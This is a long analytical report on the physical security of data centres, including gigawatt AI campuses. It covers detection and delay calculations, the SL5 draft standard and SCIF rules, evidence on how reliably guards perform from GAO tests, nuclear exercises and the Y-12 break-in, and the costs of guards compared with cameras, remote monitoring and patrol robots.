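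The formula is also valid only if sensors fail independently. Fog, a power cut or one distracted operator can affect several at once, and then 0.85 is too high. Every delay figure also depends on who is attacking and what equipment they have brought. Nuclear sites therefore use a design basis threat, a written description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. Barnett and Wilson complain in *Changing hybrid threat to data centres* that security reviews often start from the fences and cameras already in place rather than from who might realistically attack. They are consultants who advise on such matters, but the complaint is sound, because nobody can estimate how long a door will hold without specifying the attacker.

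To be effective, a response force must defeat intruders as well as interrupt them. In Snell's teaching table, ten responders facing seven attackers win with probability 0.9, while four responders facing seven win with probability 0.06, so arriving on time barely helps the smaller force. These figures assume that the responders are as capable as the attackers and actually fight. Whitehead and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard method for calculating the probability of winning. It may be close to one against a single thief, but a few unarmed guards would have very little chance against an armed group.

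Timely detection is also a poor guide to protecting against spying. Someone who wants to copy data or plant a device will stop if security seems alert, and succeeds only if nobody ever finds out. For covert attacks, NPSA therefore recommends putting barriers, access control and detection as close as possible to the asset, and not relying on delay. An alarm that comes too late to prevent damage can still ruin a spy's operation, because the owner can then replace the machine or change the keys. Layers close to the asset also help against insiders, who, as Whitehead and colleagues point out, may start at any point along the path.

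### The rules in the SL5 draft

Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard, published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, is one of the few documents on AI data centres that set a time limit for response. It focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as construction, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Much of it adapts ICD 705, the US rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms where officials handle intelligence.

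The draft requires all hardware on the protected network to be in "Red Zones". The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a barrier with no gaps, even where pipes and cables pass through. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and these must not open. It bans wireless devices and requires shielding, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a spy could pick up outside. Sensors must cover every way in and detect movement inside. Every entrance and exit needs a mantrap that requires more than one form of identification and has sensors that detect tailgating. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

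The time limit for responding to an alarm depends on how the site stores sensitive material. It is 5 minutes for open storage, where the material is accessible in the room, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where the material is kept in approved containers whenever the room is empty. The longer limit makes sense for documents, because an intruder still has to open the container. A running server can't be locked away in one when the room is empty, so a data hall would seem to need the 5-minute response.

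However, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2017, since revised) lets the official who approves a SCIF extend the response time to as much as 15 minutes if other layers of security surround it. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can be enough. This is quite generous by the logic of timely detection, since a fence without sensors gives no earlier warning and may delay an intruder by only seconds.

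In the US government's scheme, the site security manager answers to a separate accrediting official. The SL5 draft gives the accrediting role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. If the final standard keeps both this arrangement and the exception, the person deciding whether a 15-minute response is good enough would work for the company that would have to pay for a faster one. Accreditation by someone outside the company would be safer.

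Neither time limit guarantees that the response force will arrive before the intruder has finished. In the worked example, the response force takes 300 seconds, or five minutes, and interrupts only half of the intruders at the original site. If it took 15 minutes, it would interrupt none. A limit on response time needs a matching minimum for the delay that remains after the alarm, or at least a test that compares the two.

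How much of ICD 705 applies to a site depends on the threats it faces. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish between a site that prioritises preventing the theft of model weights and cryptographic keys, and one that must also counter sabotage, the theft of research ideas, or AI systems acting on their own. They add that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres.

Extra rules seem particularly necessary for sabotage. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the standard behind much of this, is meant to protect secrets from spies, eavesdroppers and burglars. It requires walls to show visible evidence of a break-in, which helps an owner judge whether a secret has been compromised but is much less useful against an intruder who came to wreck the cooling. The Red Zone rules apply to areas that process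 or store protected information, so they don't cover a transformer in the yard.

### What ordinary data centres follow

Most operators have nothing this specific to follow. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in 2026, contains 12 principles and no measurable thresholds. Some are sensible and probably underused, such as involving security staff before the company buys land or signs a lease. Under others, security should cause only as much friction as the risk justifies, and an operator choosing between two equally protective measures at the same cost should pick the one that disrupts work less. The association describes the principles as a foundation for more detailed guidance, so it would be unfair to judge them as a finished standard.

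The association's principle of defence in depth, that each layer should support the others and compensate for their weaknesses, holds for delay but only partly for detection. A strong inner door can make up for a weak fence, as the extra door in the worked example does. But an excellent sensor on the data hall door cannot make up for a poor one at the fence if the door alarm comes too late for anyone to respond.

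The British guidance is also general. NPSA says that securing a data centre follows the same process as securing any other sensitive site, and recommends that owners base their measures on their own risk assessment. DCD's *UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance* predicted that experienced operators would find the original version too general to be much use. That is probably true of the public text, but NPSA also has a restricted website with more detailed advice on covert attacks, which it does not publish openly because spies could read it.

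Outsiders find it hard to compare sites because security details are kept secret. NPSA advises operators to give customers details of their security only under a non-disclosure agreement, when bidding for a contract. CPNI's list of questions for customers includes how many security staff are on site and how the operator runs the control room. A customer worried about sabotage would also want to know how long the response takes, how long the barriers hold after the alarm, and when the operator last tested both.

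The certificates that operators show their customers mostly concern information security. TechTarget's *Data center security compliance checklist* includes SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages and protects data, along with rules for payment cards and US government cloud services. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined how well widely used standards of this kind fit a single-owner data centre used to train advanced AI models. Its main finding is that they were not designed for that purpose, but it says many of their controls remain essential.

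Most of the six main gaps that the foundation identifies concern such things as the heavy traffic between AI chips, the software that manages them, and saved copies of the model. The gap in physical security is that a site of interest to a hostile state needs better protection for its buildings and industrial equipment, and that ordinary data centre standards rarely require enough shielding against stray signals. Whether the racks hold a bank's records or an AI model, the barriers must delay an intruder until the response force arrives. But the attackers differ, and more capable ones get through every barrier faster.

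The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing catalogue of controls instead of waiting for a new standard. Thiergart and colleagues do the same with the SL5 draft, which supplements NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that many US organisations already use. This seems the quickest way forward, but the SCIF example shows why it is important to check what the original rules were for.

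### Sites that open while construction continues

These calculations all assume a finished site, but many data centres start operating long before they are complete. Verity Commercial describes a converted warehouse with four data halls, the first of which began operating in 2022 and the last of which was due in 2025. The law firm Allen Matkins describes contracts that let owners fit out more of a hall, or add whole buildings to a campus, as demand arises.

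In *Where Construction Meets Security*, David Fortune describes a live campus with more than 1,000 contractors, temporary entrances that move, and expensive equipment arriving every day before the permanent security systems are ready. He works for a supplier of temporary security systems, so he benefits if the problem sounds urgent, but his description fits what is known of the Abilene site.

If contractors come and go inside the outer fence all day, the fence no longer provides useful detection. In the worked example, the original site then has no alarm early enough for the response force to interrupt an intruder, so its chance of interruption falls from 0.5 to zero. At the site with the extra door, the sensor at the building entrance can still give enough warning, and the chance falls only from 0.85 to 0.7. Delay close to the racks is therefore particularly valuable on a campus that is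 still growing, because construction next door doesn't affect it.

The SCIF rules deal with this problem more directly than the commercial guidance does. ODNI requires every project to have a construction security plan, control over who enters the building site, and one named person responsible for its security. Builders who enter a working facility need a clearance or a cleared escort. A barrier between the working area and the construction may remove the need for escorts, which matters a great deal when there are 1,000 contractors. The rules also call for the design and construction to be done by US companies and by US citizens, permanent residents or certain others with legal protection. If the owner uses anyone else, it has to document what it has done about the risk. An AI company that needs to hire several thousand electricians quickly would find the hiring restrictions difficult to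 meet.

Some precautions have to come even earlier. NPSA advises owners to talk to planning officials at the start to keep sensitive drawings off public websites. ODNI notes that shielding costs significantly more to add after construction than to include from the beginning. The Security Industry Association says owners should consider present and future neighbours when they choose a site. On an AI campus, the future neighbour is often another building that the same company puts up later.

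During construction, the barrier between the live building and the construction site becomes the outer fence. It needs sensors, cameras and a controlled gate, and somebody has to recalculate the response time whenever the builders move a road. On a campus that opens a new building every year, this arrangement could easily last longer than the servers in the live building.

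## How reliable are guards?

An alarm stops an intruder only if someone judges it to be real and someone goes to the scene. At most data centres, guards assess the alarm, and guards or police respond. Guards also check the identity of people who arrive, search bags, escort visitors and contractors, patrol the grounds, watch camera feeds and call the emergency services.

Operators publish almost nothing about how well their guards perform. The best evidence comes from federal buildings, nuclear sites and laboratory experiments, none of which closely resembles a data centre.

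### Powers and contracts

Guards at commercial data centres are usually unarmed, although some American sites hire armed ones. In Britain, private guards do not carry guns. Private guards generally have the same powers as any citizen, plus the owner's right to refuse entry and tell people to leave. English law lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime. Most American states allow deadly force only when somebody faces death or serious injury, not to protect equipment. An unarmed guard facing an armed group can do little more than raise the alarm, lock doors and wait for the police.

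Many operators hire guards through a security company. The operator sets the instructions for each guard post, known as post orders, and the company recruits, trains and schedules the guards. The US government's Federal Protective Service (FPS) also uses contract guards, with about 13,000 at roughly 2,500 federal buildings. According to *Federal Protective Service* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, these guards may detain a visitor who refuses to take a prohibited item off the property and may seize illegal items, but they leave arrests to FPS staff.

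Under a contract like this, the customer pays for hours at a post, whether or not the guard would notice a borrowed badge. The customer can easily check whether somebody is at the desk, but it is much harder to check whether that person would notice the badge.

### Covert tests at federal buildings

GAO sent investigators into 14 federal buildings with a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The guards at the entrance found the item in 14 of 27 tests. GAO chose the buildings to vary in size, region and risk rather than at random, so the result is not a national failure rate. Even with a random sample, 14 detections in 27 tests would be compatible with a true detection rate from about a third to about two-thirds.

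FPS has run many more tests of its own. GAO reviewed 529 of them from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and excluded 41 with unsuitable or inadequate records. In the other 488, guards missed the item about half the time. The two sets of tests agree, so the result of GAO's own tests is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Tests | Number | Tests in which guards missed the item |
|---|---|---|
| FPS, from July 2009 | 53 | 35 (66%) |
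| FPS, fiscal years 2020–2023 | 488 | About half |
| GAO, first reported in July 2024 | 27 | 13 (48%) |

GAO told Congress in 2010 that the items in the oldest round included guns and knives. In 2009, GAO's own investigators had carried bomb components past the guards. Detection seems to have improved since then, but FPS only began using a standard kit of test items in every region in 2022, so some or all of the improvement may come from easier tests.

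FPS records a reason for each failure. It attributed more than 80% of failures to "human factor", about 15% to training, process or technique, and 1% to equipment. GAO considered "human factor" too broad to be useful, and FPS agreed. The written accounts often pointed to a more specific cause, such as an equipment problem, a badly conducted second search, or a guard who found the item and didn't report it.

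These results apply fairly well to bag searches at a data centre, where guards also search the belongings of people who are nearly all harmless, perhaps for something as small as a storage drive. The results apply less well to identity checks, because a federal office that serves the public has to admit strangers, whereas a data centre can turn away anyone not on the list. They provide no evidence about how guards respond to alarms.

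More recent GAO tests at Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities are more relevant to whether staff would challenge a stranger inside a data centre. Government Executive (2026) reports that investigators got into non-public areas, such as offices and treatment rooms, at eight of 16 facilities. In 25 of 26 tests, employees did not notice or respond to an investigator in a waiting room who was drinking from what looked like a bottle of alcohol. Guards were nearby in more than a quarter of those cases. Data centre staff ought to do better because they see fewer unfamiliar people than hospital staff do, but an operator should not assume that they will challenge someone who looks out of place.

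Routine inspections can give a much more favourable impression of guards than covert tests do. In 2024 an inspector general criticised the oversight of FPS's contract guards. The Department of Homeland Security, FPS's parent department, objected that the deficient visits made up less than 1% of all FPS visits to guard posts, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024). That figure is compatible with the covert tests, because a guard can be present, certified and in uniform during an inspection and still miss a baton in a bag.

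### Mock attacks at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at each nuclear plant every three years to test whether the guards can fight them off. The NRC also sets a design basis threat for plants, which covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how mock attacks on nuclear plants worked in 2025. Inspectors walk round the site, study its defences and rehearse attacks on a model of it. Serving members of US Special Operations Command help them write scenarios that test possible weaknesses. A mock attack team then tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, while a team of the plant's guards tries to stop them. Both teams use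 simulated weapons, and the normal guard shift continues to protect the plant.

The NRC rates an exercise as effective if the plant carries out its approved defence properly, and as ineffective if it does not. In a marginal exercise, the attackers reach part of a set of vital equipment, but the guards stop them before the complete set is lost. The result is indeterminate if something distorted the exercise.

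Thirty of 33 exercises were effective in 2025, one was marginal and two were ineffective. According to the NRC, 33 of 35 were effective in 2023, one was ineffective and one was indeterminate. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year.

These results are much better than those of the covert tests. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* made a similar comparison for 2014, when plants failed one exercise in 23, while US airport screeners reportedly missed 95% of mock explosives and banned weapons. But the plant's defenders know that an attack is coming, because the plant has to assemble a second team of guards for the exercise, whereas the screeners did not know they were about to be tested.

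The exercises are therefore good evidence of what armed, rehearsed and alert guards can do from prepared positions against a specified attacker. Few data centres have guards like that, so the success rate does not apply to most sites. An operator could still use the method by writing down whom the site must be able to stop, staging an intrusion and timing the response, even if the guards' only task is to call the police.

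After 2028, the NRC intends to watch each plant conduct a single exercise itself. This should cost less, but it gives the plant more influence over how hard its own test is.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium.

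The Energy Department Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A guard inside the building checked a camera and did not notice the intruders, although they were in view. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up unannounced at night. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the protesters only when they came over to surrender. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for better government oversight, says that he took 20 minutes to arrive.

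The sensors that raised the alarms worked, but the guards repeatedly showed poor judgement. Other equipment had also failed, including a fixed camera covering the area, which had been out of service for about six months because the site didn't treat camera repairs as critical. When a device broke, managers relied on stopgaps such as sending a guard to look. A senior security official thought that overusing these stopgaps, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

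Y-12's management made matters worse. One contractor ran the alarms and cameras while another employed the guards, who often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it. The guard contractor had also cut patrols to save money. Y-12 still had excellent security ratings, which relied heavily on the contractors' self-assessments. A government review two months before the break-in had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

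The Y-12 incident alone cannot give a failure rate, but it is a serious warning for data centres because Y-12 had armed guards and far more money for security than most commercial sites. Many data centres also have frequent nuisance alarms, contractors who arrive at odd hours, and security responsibilities split between landlord and tenant. A campus under construction is likely to have all of these.

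### Why guards miss things

A data centre guard may go a whole career without meeting an intruder, and people are bad at spotting rare things. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) describes an experiment in which people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did.

Nuisance alarms also make guards less reliable. Suppose a site has 30 nuisance alarms a day and one real intruder in ten years. Dismissing every alarm would be a mistake only once in about 110,000 alarms, so a guard would learn from experience to ignore them.

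Attention also fades during a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research back to Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that people watching for brief, occasional signals missed more of them after the first half-hour.

The decline can set in much sooner. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had 595 students watch characters flash on a screen for nine minutes and press a key whenever they saw a zero. All the students had ten-second breaks, during which half of them saw a score for their accuracy. The students' ability to tell zeros from other characters declined sharply without scores (an effect size of d = −1.43) but hardly at all with them (d = −0.19). These effect sizes partly reflect how consistent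 the decline was. The statistical model implies that the share of zeros detected fell by about 13 percentage points without scores and by about two with them.

A guard's shift is much longer than nine minutes and the stakes are higher, so the result may not carry over directly. In some real jobs there is no decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 specialists who examined breast scans from more than a million women (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). After examining up to 200 women's scans without a long break, the specialists still detected cancer at the same rate as at the start, and they raised fewer false alarms. But they worked at their own pace and rested when they liked. A guard cannot pause a live camera, and intruders are far rarer than cancers, which about one in 100 of the women had. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found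 only four earlier studies of the decline in real workplaces, with mixed results.

Studies of people watching security cameras test a task closer to a guard's job. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) tested 42 working camera operators and 31 novices on a 90-minute video. The participants detected half of the behaviours they were looking for and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalist operators got worse over time, while specialists performed steadily for an hour and then improved.

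Experience monitoring cameras did not help people notice an unexpected person in an experiment by Näsholm and colleagues. They asked 171 people, about half of them soldiers who regularly monitored cameras, to describe anything suspicious in a video of a staged quarrel and bicycle theft. A woman also walked through the scene in plain view for nine seconds. 55% of participants missed her when she left a suspicious parcel behind, and 79% missed her when she was dressed as a pirate. Everyone in a pilot group who had been told to look out for her saw her.

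The number of screens also matters. *Looking for trouble*, a study of camera operators' eye movements, cites prison research in which observers detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors and 84% with nine, but only 64% with 16. All these findings apply best to control rooms where guards watch live pictures throughout their shift. They are less of a concern where a sensor brings up the right camera and the guard only has to decide what it shows.

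FPS has well-documented staffing problems, although GAO did not measure how much they affect detection. Officials told GAO that posts go unfilled partly because contractors struggle to recruit, train and keep qualified guards. Over three years, Social Security offices closed for several hours or a full day on 510 occasions because they lacked guards. At some tax offices, more than half of the guard posts were empty.

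High turnover also leaves a site with inexperienced guards. If guards stay for a year on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, about 39% of them will have been there for less than six months, compared with about 10% if they stay for five years on average. New guards have had little time to learn which contractors belong on site or what the building normally sounds like at night. Low pay probably contributes to turnover, since guards can look for less tedious work at similar wages, but neither GAO nor the camera studies tested this.

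Guards also don't always receive the training they are required to have. Security Magazine reported that an earlier GAO review found that none of the contractors it examined had met the training or certification requirements for their guards. At Oak Ridge, the government reservation that includes Y-12, inspectors reported in 2005 that guards spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than the plan required. Some had signed attendance sheets for training they never received, and guards routinely worked more than 60 hours a week.

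### The case for having guards

Despite these results, few operators would want to rely on locks and cameras alone. Guards can use judgement in situations that nobody planned for. For example, a guard may notice that someone with a valid badge is drunk or frightened, while a lock will open for them anyway. Judgement matters even more if the guards are armed, because they have to distinguish an 82-year-old protester from an armed attacker.

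Guards can also intervene physically. GAO credits FPS's contract guards with stopping a shooting at a federal building in Dallas in 2019, another at a Social Security office in 2021, and an armed attempt to enter the FBI's Cincinnati office in 2022. These cases show that contract guards can stop a violent attacker, but not how often they succeed. An operator should not expect the same of unarmed guards, though one may well be enough against a lone thief or an angry former employee. A visible guard may also deter some intruders.

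Most emergencies at a data centre don't involve intruders. At three in the morning, a guard may be the only person there to smell burning, help an injured electrician or show firefighters which door to use. Counting only the intruders that guards catch therefore leaves out much of their value.

### Whether pay, testing and supervision help

Feedback has the best experimental support, though not every study has found a benefit. Robison and colleagues cite research in which soldiers trained with feedback to detect roadside bombs outperformed those trained without it, even after the feedback stopped, although their attention still faded over time. Breaks also help. Klein and Feltmate note that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour rest, or even a phone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Rotating guards between the screens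 and patrols is therefore likely to help more than telling them to pay attention.

Guards get little feedback in ordinary work because they rarely learn about the intruders they miss. Covert tests can provide it, but only if the training that follows addresses the mistake, which at FPS it often did not. After missing a mock bomb, some guards took a course on detecting explosives, but others were trained to search sensitive areas of the body. Since August 2023 FPS has had to approve each contractor's plan for correcting a failure, but GAO's data end too early to show any effect. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402–0 for a bill that would require FPS to analyse its covert tests systematically and make contractors retrain guards who fail (Government Executive, 2025).

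An operator needs many tests to establish that retraining has worked. To have a good chance of confirming a rise in detection from 50% to 70%, it would need roughly 90 tests before retraining and 90 after. Few data centres could run that many alone, but a company with dozens of sites could pool its results.

FPS has a poor record of supervising guards with software. From 2013 to 2024 the agency spent about $27 million on a system meant to verify remotely that a qualified guard was at every post. In a 2022 trial the system failed 782 of 1,487 tasks. FPS officials could not use it to identify the guards on duty during GAO's covert tests. They say most of the faults have since been fixed, but they gave GAO no documents to support this. Paper logs remain the official record. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would verify only that guards were present and qualified.

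After the break-in at Y-12, the government put the guards under the contractor that already ran the alarms and cameras. The site also repaired most of its critical equipment and took steps to reduce false alarms. These changes addressed problems that the investigators had found, but POGO was still criticising the site's security upgrades years later.

The evidence on pay is much weaker. None of these tests compared well-paid guards with badly paid ones. Nuclear guards perform well in exercises, but they also have weapons, intensive training and advance notice, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much wages matter. Better pay would probably keep guards in the job longer. To find out whether it also improves detection, an operator could raise wages at some sites first and run the same covert tests at all of them.

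Such tests are useful only if the guards don't know what to expect. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, during an inspection after the Y-12 break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in the patrol vehicle of the guard-company official escorting him. The inspectors had to rewrite the test.

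## What do guards cost, and what can replace them?

A guard post costs the same whether or not the guard would spot a hidden baton. To keep one post filled around the clock, an operator has to pay for 8,760 hours of work a year (24 × 365). A guard on a 40-hour week works 2,080 hours a year, so the post needs 4.2 full-time workers before anyone takes leave or falls ill. If each is away for 30 working days a year for holidays, sickness and training, the post needs nearly 4.8.

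At an illustrative $40 an hour, the post costs $350,400 a year. The median American guard made less than half that rate in 2025, $18.28 an hour, and only one in ten made more than $28.29, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 33-9032.00*, which uses official data. Guards' pay has probably barely risen since 2024, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers* gave a median of $18.46 for a group that also includes casino surveillance staff. Besides wages, the operator pays for the security company's payroll taxes, insurance, training, supervisors and profit.

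Commercial guard contracts are usually private, but some suppliers to the US government publish their prices. The table uses the rates in Paragon Systems' *Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2025) for the year starting 6 November 2026. Guard I is the company's cheapest grade.

| Basis | Rate per hour | One post for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median US wage, without overheads | $18.28 | $160,000 |
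| Illustrative rate | $40.00 | $350,400 |
| Guard I | $42.34 | $371,000 |
| Guard II | $63.28 | $554,000 |
| Alarm monitor | $76.43 | $670,000 |
| Guard II, armed | $81.73 | $716,000 |

A large customer could probably negotiate lower prices. Prices also vary by location, and Paragon charges only $65.75 for an armed guard in Culpeper, Virginia. Overtime shifts cost about 20% more than the normal Guard II rate, and emergency deployments 40% more, so an operator that waits for a threat before adding guards pays more for them.

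Actual government spending is near the middle of the table. GAO reports that the Federal Protective Service spent almost $1.7 billion on its contract guards in fiscal year 2024, or about $131,000 per guard. If they all worked full time, a post would cost about $550,000. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists an October 2026 contract worth up to $69.1 million over five years for guards at a government office complex in Maryland. With an estimated 99 full-time staff, that is up to about $140,000 per person per year. A commercial data centre with unarmed guards probably pays less.

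### Guarding a gigawatt campus

Suppose an AI campus with a gigawatt of computing equipment has 20 guard posts, covering its gates, loading bays, reception desks, control room and patrols. Staffing them around the clock takes at least 84 full-time guards. They cost $7 million a year at $40 an hour, or $14.3 million at Paragon's rate for armed guards.

Estimates of what such a campus costs to build vary widely. The broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said $50–60 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects up to $47 billion for the next generation of Nvidia equipment, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA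 Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Guarding the campus for a year costs a tiny fraction of any of these estimates. It comes to 0.016% of $44 billion, or about as much as the computing hardware in two racks by Bernstein's figures.

Guarding is better compared with the cost of an idle hour, because both are costs of running the site. Epoch AI models a typical American gigawatt AI data centre as costing $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including replacing servers as they age. That is $8.5 billion a year, or about $970,000 an hour. A year of guarding therefore costs about as much as seven idle hours. Epoch AI's total would rise to about $13 billion a year if the servers lasted three years, and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven.

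Customers may pay far more for computing power than it costs to provide. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that renting a gigawatt of AI chips for a year costs about $12 billion at a conservative rate, but up to $50 billion for large clusters available soon. An idle hour would lose $1.4 million in rent at the lower figure and $5.7 million at the higher one. At the higher figure, the rent lost in about 75 minutes would pay for the 20 guard posts. That figure reflects an acute shortage of computing power, so it may not last.

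Whether guards are worth their cost depends on how much they reduce the risk. If sabotage stopped the campus for six months, the loss at Epoch AI's annual cost would be $4.25 billion, and the guards would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of this by about 1 in 600. Open sabotage of ordinary data centres seems to be much rarer. At one attack per 9,000 site-years, the illustrative rate used earlier for Uptime's records, even perfect guards would save only $470,000 a year on average, enough for one or two posts. To justify 20 posts, the operator has to believe that a large AI campus attracts far more attackers than an ordinary data centre, or that the guards' other work is worth most of the money. Either could well be true, particularly since the strikes in the Gulf, although guards could not have stopped those.

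Small sites pay more for guards per megawatt. At $40 an hour, a 10-megawatt data centre with three posts spends about $105,000 per megawatt each year, compared with $7,000 for the gigawatt campus. Small sites therefore have the strongest financial reason to look for substitutes, though they usually have the least money to test whether those substitutes work.

### Security's share of the building budget

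Operators pay for guards from a site's running budget, but usually pay for fences, cameras and locks from its construction budget. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) puts physical protection at 5% or less of the construction budget at many data centres, and sometimes under 1% at major companies building at scale. The Security Industry Association, which published the report in October 2025, represents companies that sell security equipment, and Dunton is managing partner of a security firm, so both have an interest in persuading operators to spend more. The figures are based on the experience of suppliers and operators, not on audited accounts.

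Even if they are right, a small share of a huge budget can buy a lot of security. Quartz (2026) reports a forecast by the property company JLL that the average data centre will cost $11.3 million per megawatt to build in 2026, a figure far too low to include AI servers. At that price, 5% of the cost of a 20-megawatt site is $11.3 million, and 0.5% of the cost of a gigawatt campus is $56.5 million. The campus has more fence and more doors, but probably not 50 times as much of either, so spending a lower percentage on security does not prove that it is worse protected.

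Dunton says security is often the first item cut in value engineering, a review in which the project team looks for savings, often late in the design. She adds that data centres cut it less often than other industries do, because cuts can cause trouble with audits and compliance. Fences and gates normally belong to the construction contract, while cameras and access control belong to security, and nobody may be in charge of making them work together. Some owners discover only after the warranty has expired that important components are missing or were installed incorrectly.

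Leaving out security equipment can easily create a need for guards. If the project team saves $1 million by omitting an automatic gate, and the entrance then has to be guarded day and night, paying for the guards uses up the saving in less than three years. The project still meets its budget because somebody else pays for the guards. Owners also have to rely on temporary measures when some perimeter systems are not working by the time the data centre opens.

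### Cameras that raise the alarm

According to Dunton, a main reason operators adopt new security technology is to rely less on on-site guards. The most widely useful example is probably video analytics, software designed to distinguish a person from a fox or a moving branch in camera images. It sends events that look suspicious to a human operator and discards the rest.

Users told Dunton that the software had cut nuisance alarms by as much as 90% after a learning period. This is the best reported result, not the average, and it does not come from a controlled comparison. It also does not measure how many real intrusions the software misses, and software can cut nuisance alarms by suppressing real ones too.

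The site in the earlier example detects 57% of intruders, mainly because its control-room operator dismisses four in ten genuine alarms. Suppose that, with fewer nuisance alarms, the operator dismisses only one in 20. If the software passes on 90% of genuine alarms, the site now detects 81% of intruders. If it passes on only 60%, the site detects 54%, slightly fewer than before, even though the control room receives far fewer alarms. To find out what share of genuine alarms the software passes on, the company running the site needs to test it with people playing intruders, including at night and in bad weather.

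The software can also perform worse after it has passed such a test. A new building may block a camera, or construction traffic may make the scene unlike anything the software was trained on. Dunton reports that small mismatches between software versions routinely break the connections between security systems. An operator therefore has to repeat the tests after updates and building work.

Radar and thermal cameras let a site monitor a larger area. Radar uses radio waves to detect moving objects over a wide area, day or night, but buildings block its view, and it can't tell an employee from a trespasser. A thermal camera forms a picture from heat, so people stand out at night, but the picture is usually too coarse to identify anyone, and fog or heavy rain shortens the camera's range. Requiring both to detect something before the alarm sounds involves the same trade-off as the paired sensors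 described earlier.

### Watching from somewhere else

A remote monitoring centre lets one team watch many sites. Its staff can check an alarm on camera, talk to a visitor over an intercom, unlock a gate and call the police. At Paragon's rates, an alarm monitor costs almost as much as an armed guard, perhaps because the company asks for at least three years of experience in armed security or policing. The savings therefore depend on sharing each post between sites. If one post covers ten sites, each site pays $67,000 a year instead of $670,000.

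Nuisance alarms limit how many sites one person can cover. If each of ten sites has 30 alarms a day and every alarm takes five minutes to check, the work takes 25 hours a day, more than one post can provide. If video analytics cuts the alarms to three per site, the work takes two and a half hours. Even then, a genuine alarm has about a one in ten chance of arriving while the person monitoring is busy with another, and any wait leaves the response force less time.

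The assumption that alarms arrive evenly is also optimistic. A storm can set off sensors at several sites in the same hour. A failed network connection can leave a remotely monitored site with nobody watching it, so the site needs a second connection along a different route and someone nearby who can take over.

Remote staff also can't meet the police at the gate. Dunton recommends agreeing in advance how emergency services will get in and communicate by radio, and rehearsing the plan. This is sensible at any data centre, but essential when nobody on site can let responders in.

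### Patrol robots and drones

Four-legged robots can walk a patrol route with cameras and other sensors. Boston Dynamics charges $175,000 to $300,000 for its robot, Spot, depending on the customer's needs, according to Fortune (2026). Entrepreneur's *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs* gives a starting price of $165,000 for the Vision 60 from its competitor Ghost Robotics. Merry Frayne, a product director at Boston Dynamics, claims that customers typically recover the cost within two years. Both companies promote the robots as cheaper than human guards, who cost about $150,000 a year according to Entrepreneur.

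For the seller's payback claim to hold, a $175,000 robot must save $87,500 a year for two years. At the Guard I rate, that is about 2,070 hours of guarding a year, or one full-time guard. A $300,000 robot must replace 3,540 hours of guarding a year, about 40% of a round-the-clock post. Repairs, software and the wages of whoever watches the robot's video raise these figures.

A site that pays guards to walk long, uneventful patrols might save this much. The claim is less plausible if those guards also answer alarms, because the site then has to keep them as well as the robot. The comparison with $150,000 is also easy to misread. That figure is close to what the US government pays for one full-time guard, but a round-the-clock post needs more than four guards, and a robot has to stop to recharge.

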